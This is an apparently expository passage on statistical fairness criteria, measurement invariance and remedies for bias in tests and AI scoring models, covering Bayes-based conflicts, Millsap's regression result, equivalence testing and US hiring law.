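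Suppose a test passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. The base rate, which is the share of applicants who are qualified, is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The table assumes 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 160 |
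| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Selected people who are qualified | 80% | 50% |
| Rejected people who are unqualified | 80% | 94% |

Separation holds, but independence and sufficiency fail. Among the people hired, one in five from the first group is unqualified, compared with one in two from the second.

Bayes' theorem explains the difference:

odds of being qualified if selected = odds before the test × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

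The last factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in both groups. Multiplying by it changes odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1 in the first group, and odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 1 in the second. With unequal base rates, the predictive values can match only if this factor differs between the groups, which violates separation. The two criteria are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the test makes no errors.

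The company could raise the second group's cut-off until 80% of those selected were qualified. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread among qualified and unqualified people, only about 38% of the group's qualified applicants would then pass, down from 80%.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, trace this result in machine learning to two 2017 papers, one by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and one by Alexandra Chouldechova. Test researchers had found similar conflicts in the 1970s. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Richard Darlington expressed several criteria as correlations in 1971. The table shows how strongly group membership must correlate with the test score under each criterion if it correlates at 0.2 with the true outcome. Here sufficiency means Cleary's requirement of a single regression line,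 and separation means that group and score are uncorrelated once the outcome is held constant.

| Correlation of score with outcome | Sufficiency | Separation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first two criteria agree only when the score predicts the outcome perfectly. As the test becomes less accurate, sufficiency requires a larger group difference, while separation allows only a smaller one.

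### How separation differs from invariance

Separation resembles the definition of an item without DIF, P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ). Both condition on a person's true state and require that group membership add no further information. If the trait had only two levels, qualified and unqualified, and X were the decision, the two conditions would be the same.

In most applications, the parallel between DIF analysis and separation is not strict. DIF analysis conditions on an unobservable continuous trait, while separation usually conditions on an observed category, such as whether a student dropped out, which may depend on much besides the trait. DIF analysis tests answers to items, which are evidence about the trait and often count towards the matching score, whereas separation tests selection decisions, which are forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome.

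The difference between a continuous trait and a category matters even if the outcome contains no error. Suppose people are qualified exactly when θ is above some level. A group's sensitivity is then the average of P(D = 1 | θ) over its qualified members. Invariance makes P(D = 1 | θ) the same in both groups, but their sensitivities can still differ if one group has a larger share of qualified members just above that level.

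Separation can also hold when invariance fails. Suppose a test passes 60% of barely qualified people and 90% of highly qualified people in the reference group, but only 55% and 85% in the focal group. If the reference group's qualified members are split evenly between the two levels, and two-thirds of the focal group's are highly qualified, the test's sensitivity is 75% in both groups, even though focal-group members are five percentage points less likely to pass than equally qualified reference-group members.

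### Why error rates differ under invariance

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, studied selection with a strictly invariant test. In their model, people above a certain trait level are suitable, and the institution accepts everyone who scores above a single cut-off, which is the same for both groups. The trait is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups but different means, and scores rise linearly with it. They call a procedure selection invariant if its sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are equal across groups, which amounts to separation and sufficiency together.

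Under these assumptions, the test provably can't be selection invariant. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in the group with the higher mean, and specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the other group.

Their numerical example has only two trait levels, 1 and 2. Both are above the suitability threshold of 0, so everyone is suitable and the only possible mistake is to reject someone. Scores equal the trait plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the institution accepts scores above 0. It rejects 16% of people at level 1 and 2% at level 2, whatever their group. In the lower group, 80% of people are at level 1, so the institution rejects about 13% of the group (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%). In the higher group, only 20% are at level 1, and it rejects about 5%.

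This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship absent from every subgroup appears when the subgroups are pooled. Mistakes are most common near the cut-off, where more of the lower group's suitable members are. The pattern reverses among unsuitable people, because more of the higher group's members are just below the cut-off. The gap in positive predictive value also reflects regression to the group mean, which also causes the false gap at equal labels.

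The institution could equalise the rejection rates by lowering the lower group's cut-off to about −0.55. But equally able people would then have different chances of wrongful rejection. At level 1, for example, the chance would be 6% in one group and 16% in the other.

Borsboom and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size whose means were one standard deviation apart, with reliability ranging from 1 down to 0.70. An institution accepted the top 5% or the top 25% of the combined population. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points whenever reliability was below 1. The gap in positive predictive value grew as reliability fell, reaching up to 20 points. Differences in specificity and negative predictive value were smaller and became serious only when the institution accepted 25%.

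A mean difference of one standard deviation is large, so the gap will be smaller in many applications. But these calculations use the reliability among actual applicants, which can be lower than in the general population. Borsboom and colleagues note that SAT scores have a reliability above 0.80, and often above 0.90, in the general population, while applicants to any one university are more alike. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 in a population with a trait variance of 80, its reliability is only 0.6 among applicants with a trait variance of 30.

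Heesen and Romeijn showed that the conflict can arise even without normal distributions or a linear test. They assume that the chance of acceptance rises with the trait and depends on nothing else, and that the groups' trait distributions have the same general shape, which must be log-concave (as normal, uniform and exponential distributions are). If these distributions differ only in their means, the positive and negative predictive values must both differ between the groups.

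Sensitivity usually differs between groups too, but it can be equal if the trait's distribution has an exponential upper tail. The trait is then distributed the same way among people above the threshold in each group, whatever the group's mean, so neither group has a larger share of barely suitable people. This fits the explanation of the paradox.

Heesen and Romeijn also corrected the 2008 paper's result for groups with unequal variances, which had one set of inequalities reversed. In the corrected version, either sensitivity and positive predictive value differ between the groups, or specificity and negative predictive value do, so selection invariance still fails. Which pair must differ depends on how far each group's mean is from the threshold, measured in that group's own standard deviations.

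More precise measurement near the cut-off would reduce the differences but not eliminate them. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra items to everyone who scores in that region, which treats the groups the same.

Another option is to use group membership when estimating each person's trait, which makes the estimates more accurate. Howard Wainer, a statistician whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, accepts this for diagnosis, where he thinks a test should measure as accurately as possible. He rejects it for selection, which he sees as a contest in which people with the same score should be treated alike. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that if an institution accepts more unsuitable people from a minority group, their colleagues may notice and become prejudiced against the whole group.

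### Millsap's result on regression lines

In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that Cleary's requirement of a single regression line generally conflicts with invariance when the groups differ in the trait.

The result assumes that a single trait ξ underlies both the test score X and the criterion score Z, and that both depend on it linearly:

X = τ_X + λ_X ξ + δ

Z = τ_Z + λ_Z ξ + ε

Strict invariance must hold for the criterion as well as the test, so the groups may differ only in the mean κ and variance φ of the trait. The line that predicts Z from X in group g has the slope

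slope = (λ_Z / λ_X) × ρ_g

where ρ_g is the reliability of the test in that group. With the same error variance in both groups, reliability is equal only if the trait variances are equal. As Olivera Aguilar (2010) explains in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, a thesis that Millsap supervised, strict invariance and equal slopes can therefore hold together only when the groups' trait variances are the same.

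If they are, the intercepts of the two regression lines differ by

λ_Z (1 − ρ)(κ₁ − κ₂)

The difference in intercepts is zero only if the trait means are equal or the test is perfectly reliable. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) shows that, with equal slopes and positive loadings, the group with the higher trait mean must have the higher intercept. A common regression line therefore overpredicts the other group's criterion scores.

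Suppose, as before, that first-language speakers average 50 on extraversion, second-language speakers (the focal group) average 45, and the test's reliability is 0.8. Among people with the same score on an invariant test, second-language speakers are then one point less extraverted on average. If each point of extraversion adds $2,000 to anyone's annual sales, they sell $2,000 less per year on average. The table shows what happens if the test also scores every second-language speaker too low by a fixed amount.

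| Bias against the focal group | Focal group's sales at equal scores | Invariant test? | Equal regression lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 lower | Yes | No |
| 1 point | $400 lower | No | No |
| 1.25 points | The same | No | Yes |
| 4 points | $4,400 higher | No | No |

The regression lines coincide only when the test is biased by 1.25 points. Borsboom and colleagues point out the odd consequence that a test maker could remove predictive bias by adding items biased against the lower-scoring group.

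When the test is biased against second-language speakers by one point, a common line still predicts slightly higher sales for them than they achieve. Many researchers would wrongly take that as a sign that the test doesn't disadvantage them. Wicherts and Millsap made the general point in the title of a 2009 article, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*.

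The last row shows that both conditions can fail at once. A large bias violates both, so Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) go too far in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* when they write that, if latent means differ, the absence of one kind of invariance implies the presence of the other.

### Predicting grades from the SAT

Culpepper and colleagues, including Millsap, tested measurement and prediction invariance in College Board data on Black, Hispanic and White students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. They used three SAT subtests and high school grades to predict first-year college grades. To correct for random error in one predictor, they used the others as instruments, which are variables related to the trait but not to that predictor's error.

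On the mathematics subtest, invariance was rejected in 74.5% of the Black–White comparisons and 29.9% of the Hispanic–White ones. Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same level of the common factor. The writing subtest showed no such differences. Nearly a quarter of the significant differences in regression intercepts were no longer significant after correction for measurement error.

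These results fit the idea that some of the well-known overprediction of minority students' grades comes from unreliable scores. But instrumental-variable estimates are less precise than ordinary ones, so some differences may have lost statistical significance for that reason alone.

The mathematics result is also hard to interpret because the model assumes one factor behind mathematics, writing, reading and school grades. If some students had worse mathematics teaching than their other skills would suggest, they might truly be weaker in mathematics, and the model would count that weakness as measurement bias. Like other invariance tests, the method also assumes that at least one indicator is fair.

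### What an auditor can conclude

Equal regression lines are weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in each group. They are evidence of bias if the groups differ in the trait, the test is imperfectly reliable, and Millsap's other assumptions hold. Unequal lines don't show that the measurement is biased either, because an invariant test can produce them.

The invariant test can wrongly appear to favour either group, depending on the direction of the regression. Suppose extraversion explains 40% of the variance in sales within each group. Second-language speakers then sell less than first-language speakers with the same test score, which seems to show that the test favours second-language speakers. But among people with equal sales, second-language speakers score three points lower on the test, which seems to show that it favours first-language speakers.

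Running both regressions can still show that the invariant single-factor model doesn't hold. Under invariance and equal slopes, the group with the higher trait mean must have the higher intercept in both directions, so the model is wrong if a group has the higher intercept in one direction and the lower in the other. Olivera Aguilar simulated a formal test of this model and found that its χ² statistic had little power to detect bias with one predictor and more with two.

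Comparing groups' error rates also doesn't establish whether a model is invariant. The rates can differ under an invariant model because the groups' trait distributions differ, and they can match under a biased one, as in the example where both sensitivities were 75%. An auditor who knows the reliability and can estimate the trait distributions could calculate the gap expected under invariance and compare it with the observed gap. Without that calculation, a difference in sensitivity doesn't show that the model treats equally able people differently.

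Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complained that psychologists had largely ignored Millsap's result. As an example, he cited John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, who had concluded from the rarity of differences in prediction that test bias was "scientifically dead". Defenders of the regression criterion question how much Millsap's result matters in practice. In a reply to Borsboom, the psychologist Lee Anna Clark called Millsap's point narrow and argued that it makes no difference in real settings.

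Clark's reply is partly right. If the criterion is fair and the other assumptions hold, the bias that equal regression lines can hide is

(1 − ρ)/ρ × the true difference between the groups' means

This is only 0.03 standard deviations when the reliability is 0.9 and the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, but it is 0.43 when the reliability is 0.7 and the true difference is 1 standard deviation.

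The limit disappears if the criterion is biased. Suppose the test scores second-language speakers four points too low, and managers also give them smaller accounts that reduce their sales by $4,400. The two disadvantages cancel, so the regression lines coincide.

Another defence is that predictive bias matters in its own right. An employer has to use one prediction equation for everyone, and a forecast that is consistently wrong for one group can deny its members jobs or place them in courses they fail, even if the measurement is sound. The regression criterion also needs only observed scores, while an invariance test needs a latent variable model that may be wrong. Borsboom and colleagues answer that the result depends on which criterion the researcher picks and when they measure it, so first-year grades and graduation might lead to different conclusions about the same test.

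Defenders of equal error rates can accept the mathematics and still reject invariance as a sufficient standard. Hutchinson and Mitchell distinguish researchers who treated fairness as a property of a test from those, such as Robert Thorndike and Nancy Cole, who treated it as a property of how people use a test. In 1973 Cole proposed that people who can succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. If qualified members of one group are rejected more often, the test's errors harm them more, and treating people with the same trait level equally may not make up for that harm.

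This is a reasonable aim for a selection policy, but it conflicts with giving equally able people equal chances. Borsboom and colleagues regard both as widely shared intuitions about fairness, one for individuals and the other for groups. Statistics can show how much of one an institution gives up for the other, but not which matters more. Robert Linn similarly wrote in 1976 that values are implicit in the models and need explicit discussion.

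### Is the construct a legitimate basis for the decision?

Invariance also doesn't establish that an institution should select on the construct at all. Its definition relates the score to the trait and the group and doesn't include the decision. The company could remove all measurement bias from its extraversion score and still use it to hire for jobs that introverts do just as well.

Part of this objection is about relevance, and evidence on prediction can help answer it. If extraversion is unrelated to job performance, the company has no good reason to select on it. If it does predict sales, someone still has to judge whether sales are the right measure of performance, because customers may simply prefer sellers who talk like themselves.

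The other part is about justice, and it remains even if the construct is relevant. A test can accurately measure the effects of unequal schooling and still pass every DIF analysis. People who think a university should select on current skill, whatever its causes, and people who think it should compensate for unequal opportunities could both accept the same invariance result.

Separation and sufficiency also have this problem, because each depends on an outcome that someone has chosen as the mark of a qualified person. Independence needs no such outcome, but only because it ignores qualifications. A DAF analysis at least requires the analyst to name the attribute that is supposed to justify the decision, so critics have something specific to challenge.

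Psychometricians can reply that invariance was never meant to settle these questions, and that without it nobody knows what the institution is selecting on. Borsboom and colleagues prefer invariance to equal regression lines as a definition of an unbiased test, but they don't equate it with fairness. They doubt that anyone can define fair test use unambiguously.

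## What should be done when a test flags a difference?

A flagged difference is a reason to investigate, because DIF and invariance tests don't show what caused it and can flag a trivial difference when the sample is large. They can also miss a serious bias when the sample is small, so the lack of a flag doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Showing that a difference is small

Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, point out that significance tests give test developers a bad incentive. Developers often bear a cost when invariance fails, and a small sample or an imprecise measure makes failure less likely. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε (epsilon), before collecting any data, and then tests

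H₀: |gap| ≥ ε against H₁: |gap| < ε

The test assumes that the gap is too large unless there is enough evidence against that in the data. A common way to run it at the 5% level is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −ε and ε.

Suppose the company tolerates a gap of up to one point between equally extraverted first- and second-language speakers, and the interview model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 around their expected value. The table shows two possible audits.

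| People per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | No significant difference | Fails: the gap may be too large |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Significant difference | Passes: the gap is under one point |

The two tests give different results both times, and the equivalence test's result is more useful. With fewer than about 195 people per group, even an observed gap of zero would not pass, so a developer with a fair model has a reason to collect more data. An equivalence test would also help with the kindergarten retention algorithm, where DAF seemed to disappear at high cut-offs, because a lack of positive decisions would not have been evidence of fairness under that test.

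Equivalence tests don't correct for a poor matching variable. Random error in the questionnaire alone can produce a false gap of one point, which is already at the limit, so the analyst has to correct for error in the labels first.

For DIF analysis, Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini cite an equivalence version of the Mantel-Haenszel test that Casabianca and Lewis published in 2018. Their own tests are for predictive models. They wanted to know whether a computerised diagnosis of learning disabilities in Israeli higher education needs separate models for men and women. They fit a logistic regression in each group and compare the two models in three ways:

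- Descriptive equivalence means that the models have similar coefficients.
- Individual predictive equivalence means that they give similar log odds to the same people.
- Performance equivalence means that they are about equally accurate, judged by the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome.

With suitable limits, each kind of equivalence implies the next, but not the reverse. Two models can weight two correlated features differently and still give everyone nearly the same prediction. They can also be equally accurate while making mistakes on different people, so performance equivalence is the weakest evidence that one model is adequate for both groups.

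### From item bias to changed decisions

Choosing ε is easier when the gap is measured in units that people care about. Delta and pseudo-R² are poor guides to how many people get a different decision because of a biased item. Roger Millsap and Oi-Man Kwok published a method in 2004 that calculates this from the factor model. An analyst can use the loadings, intercepts, residual variances and trait distributions to work out what share of each group scores above a cut-off and how many of those people are truly above the matching trait level.

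True group differences would distort a direct comparison of these shares. The analyst therefore gives the focal group the reference group's trait distribution while keeping the focal group's own item parameters, and calculates

AI ratio = expected share of the focal group selected / share of the reference group selected

AI stands for adverse impact. This ratio equals 1 under strict invariance even if the groups differ in the trait, unlike the ratio of raw selection rates that employers use.

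*Exploring the Impact of Deleting (or Retaining) a Biased Item* (Ozcan and Lai, 2024) extends the method to choosing which items to drop. Their R package, unbiasr, removes one item at a time and recalculates the AI ratio, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Their example is the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire on which people who score 16 or more out of 60 screen positive. The estimates come from an earlier study of 4,903 older adults in China and 1,903 in the Netherlands. Six items were biased.

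| Items used | AI ratio | Overall sensitivity | Overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| Without "good" | 0.977 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| Without "failure" | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.932 |
| Without "depressed" | 0.904 | 0.882 | 0.931 |

According to the model, 45.7% of the Chinese group and 14.4% of the Dutch group screen positive. An AI ratio of 0.908 means that about 41.5% of the Dutch group would do so if they were as depressed as the Chinese group. The item bias therefore accounts for about four percentage points, and most of the 31-point gap comes from a difference in estimated depression. (As in any such analysis, that split depends on the other 14 items being fair.)

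Dropping "good" removes most of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropping "depressed" makes the bias slightly worse, because its effect was partly cancelling that of other items. Removing "failure" as well as "good" would raise the ratio to 0.999, but the researchers recommend keeping "failure" because the further gain is small and overall accuracy would fall.

These figures are more an illustration than a finding about the CES-D. Ozcan and Lai treated four-point ratings as continuous, took the correlations between factors from a study of older Mexican Americans, and could not calculate the uncertainty of the results. They also warn that deleting an item can narrow the construct. A depression questionnaire without an item on loss of interest and pleasure might classify people more fairly but leave out a central part of depression. Deleting an item from a short questionnaire can also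 noticeably lower its reliability.

A company whose model scores six interview questions separately could use the same calculation to decide whether to drop one. If the model has a single output, there is no separate score to drop, so the company has to find the cause of the gap and change the model.

### Looking for the cause

Experts usually begin by reviewing a flagged item's content. The CES-D's "good" item asks whether people felt just as good as others, so norms of modesty might explain why the two groups answer it differently. But reviewers can think of a plausible explanation for almost any item, and the DIF statistic can't confirm it.

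One check is to match people on a second attribute as well. If a geometry question no longer shows DIF when the analyst matches on geometry skill as well as the total score, the total score was leaving out a relevant skill. In the interview model, the gap at equal extraversion might likewise disappear once the analyst also matches on fluency in the interview language. That would suggest that fluency accounts for the gap, but fluency isn't part of extraversion, so the gap would still be bias. Statistics can identify the second attribute, but someone has to decide whether it belongs to the construct.

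Even then, the evidence shows only an association. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues that DIF and similar criteria are good for detecting disparities but can't establish whether and how group membership causes them. Youmi Suk and Weicong Lyu proposed a causal definition of DIF in *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2025). An item has causal DIF if it would work differently in two hypothetical worlds, one where people were assigned to the first group and one where they were assigned to the other.

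Many statisticians object that nobody can assign people to a sex or a race, so it is unclear what the comparison means. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, accept this objection and look for something that researchers can change. In one of their examples, a 2019 algebra question from New York State's Regents exams, pupils needed to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. English learners may differ from other pupils in whether they know these words, which makes the question unfair because the vocabulary is irrelevant to algebra. They may also differ in how much algebra they learned in lessons taught in their second language, but that difference does not make the question unfair.

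Let Y₁ be a pupil's answer after a short lesson on the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-", and Y₀ the answer without that knowledge, each scored 1 if correct. In the simplest case, where the groups have the same distribution of ability, the item has what Suk and Lyu call separable DIF if

P(Y₁ = 1 | θ) ≠ P(Y₀ = 1 | θ)

at some ability level. When the groups differ in ability, as they probably do here, the definition also holds fixed the conditions in which pupils learned algebra. Researchers could test either version by giving the lesson to randomly chosen pupils just before the exam. For an SAT question from the 1980s about a basketball team's record, on which boys did much better than girls, they could randomly assign a lesson on the rules of basketball.

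Suk and Lyu also estimate the effect without an experiment, using machine-learning methods that adjust for background variables such as family income and immigration status. This requires two strong assumptions. The irrelevant component must match group membership exactly, so that every boy knows the sport and no girl does, and group membership must not affect the answer in any other way among people of equal ability. Under these assumptions, the causal effect equals the adjusted gap between the groups at a given ability. The estimate would be the same whether the true cause was vocabulary or, say, reading speed, so only an experiment or outside knowledge can identify the cause. The method also needs known ability or trustworthy anchor items.

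Experiments are much easier with a trained model than with a test, because the analyst can change one input and score the same person again. If human transcribers correct the speech recogniser's errors and the gap between first- and second-language speakers falls from three points to one, transcription errors caused two of the three points. The company would do better to replace the recogniser than to adjust the personality model.

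### Comparing the remedies

When the fault is in the labels, a team can sometimes repair them with a measurement model before training. Other remedies change the features, the training data, the training objective or the scoring rule. The table shows how several remedies affected accuracy and a group difference. The studies measured group differences differently, so their sizes aren't comparable.

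| Remedy | Study | Accuracy | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove features that reveal gender | Booth and colleagues | Correlation 0.46 → 0.38 | Women's correlation minus men's: 0.09 → 0.00 |
| Standardise features within each sex | Booth and colleagues | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Remove features that differ by native language at equal human scores | Loukina and colleagues | 0.71 → 0.67 | Error variance explained by language at equal human scores: 6.2% → 3.0% |
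| Train a separate model for each native language | Loukina and colleagues | 0.71 → 0.72 | 6.2% → 13.5% |
| Add AI-written essays to the training data | Badola and colleagues | Agreement 0.826 → 0.825 to 0.833 | Range of the groups' average differences: 0.03 → 0.03 to 0.07 |

**Removing features.** In their study of video interviews, Booth and colleagues trained a model to predict gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. About 3,770 of some 6,000 features remained, almost all of them words. The difference in accuracy between women and men disappeared, though equal accuracy doesn't establish invariance. The predictions also explained less of the variance in the ratings' rank order, 14% instead of 21%, so some of the deleted features must have carried information about hireability as well as gender. The ratio of selection rates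 rose from 0.76 to 0.87, but random selection would average about 0.82 in this sample, so that improvement may be noise.

**Standardising features within groups.** The same team subtracted each sex's average from every feature and divided by that sex's standard deviation. This made gender harder to recognise from voices and faces, but recognition from words rose from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Booth and colleagues point to known differences in how men and women use language, but the standardising itself may be the cause. Most people never use a given word, and after standardising, a count of zero becomes one number for all men and a slightly different number for all women. An algorithm that splits on exact values can identify gender from that number.

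**Changing the training data.** A team can collect more data from a group, give its members more weight or generate artificial examples. Badola and colleagues at ETS tried generating essays in 2026. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five student essays with the same score from one racial or ethnic group, and asked the models to infer the writers' group and then write new essays that would earn that score. The models guessed the group correctly for only about a third of the usable essays. GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of which essays they were shown. The researchers then added about 1,200 to 3,000 generated essays to their scoring model's training data, leaving out those meant to represent White students.

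The original model scored every group higher than human raters did, by 0.15 standard deviations overall. With the generated essays, this fell to between −0.01 and 0.06, and agreement with human scores hardly changed. The overscoring fell about as much for White students as for everyone else, although no essays had been added for them, and the differences between groups did not shrink. The new essays therefore seem to have corrected a general tendency to score too high, although Badola and colleagues conclude that such data can help reduce bias. Essays based on a wrong guess worked about as well as those based on a right one, so the benefit probably didn't come from imitating a group's style. The evidence on group differences is also imprecise, since the evaluation included only 98 Asian students, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.06 for their average. In addition, the researchers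 used the evaluation essays to choose the final version of each model.

More data from a group can help only if the features carry the relevant information. In the Facebook study, training on Black users did not improve predictions of depression for Black users.

**Penalties during training.** Instead of changing the data, a team can change what the algorithm tries to achieve:

minimise (average squared error) + λ × (group difference)²

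*Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) describes a related method for automated recruitment, which removes information about gender and ethnicity during a neural network's training. The effect of a penalty depends on which group difference it targets. Suppose the groups are the same size and truly average 50 and 45 on extraversion, and an unbiased model can tell from the features which group a person belongs to. If the penalty is on the difference in average scores and λ is 1, the best solution lowers every score in the first group by two points and raises every score in the second by two. The gap in averages falls from five points to one, but equally extraverted people from the two groups now get scores four points apart. The penalty has created measurement bias and added 4 to the average squared error. Penalising the gap among people with equal labels would avoid this if the labels were accurate.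 With noisy labels, the penalty would also act against the false gap that a fair model shows.

**Separate scoring.** A team can also give each group its own model, cut-off or scoring formula. This can be more accurate if people in different groups express the same trait differently, but in Loukina and colleagues' study this approach more than doubled the score differences between language groups among people with equal human scores. Ozcan and Lai add that using different formulas raises its own fairness concerns, even when the formulas come from a correct model of partial invariance.

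### The legal limit on group-adjusted scores

US law rules out some of these remedies in hiring. In the 1980s, some psychometricians favoured group norming, which converts each applicant's raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits this. When selecting people for jobs or promotion, an employer may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for correcting a known bias, so an employer that finds its model scores women three points too low can't add three points to every woman's score. It has to fix or replace the model.

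Booth and colleagues read the Act as also prohibiting standardising features within each sex, and as preventing facial-expression software from using skin colour to correct its poorer performance on darker skin. This is an interpretation, since the Act's wording refers to test results and doesn't mention a model's inputs. It is a natural one, though, because with either method the same interview could get different scores depending on the applicant's group. Separate models for men and women would have the same problem, whereas removing a feature for everyone leaves a single scoring rule.

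A single rule can still select one group much less often, which may lead to a discrimination claim under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For example, Booth and colleagues suggest that an employer might justify a measure of strength for a warehouse job that involves heavy lifting, even though it favours men.
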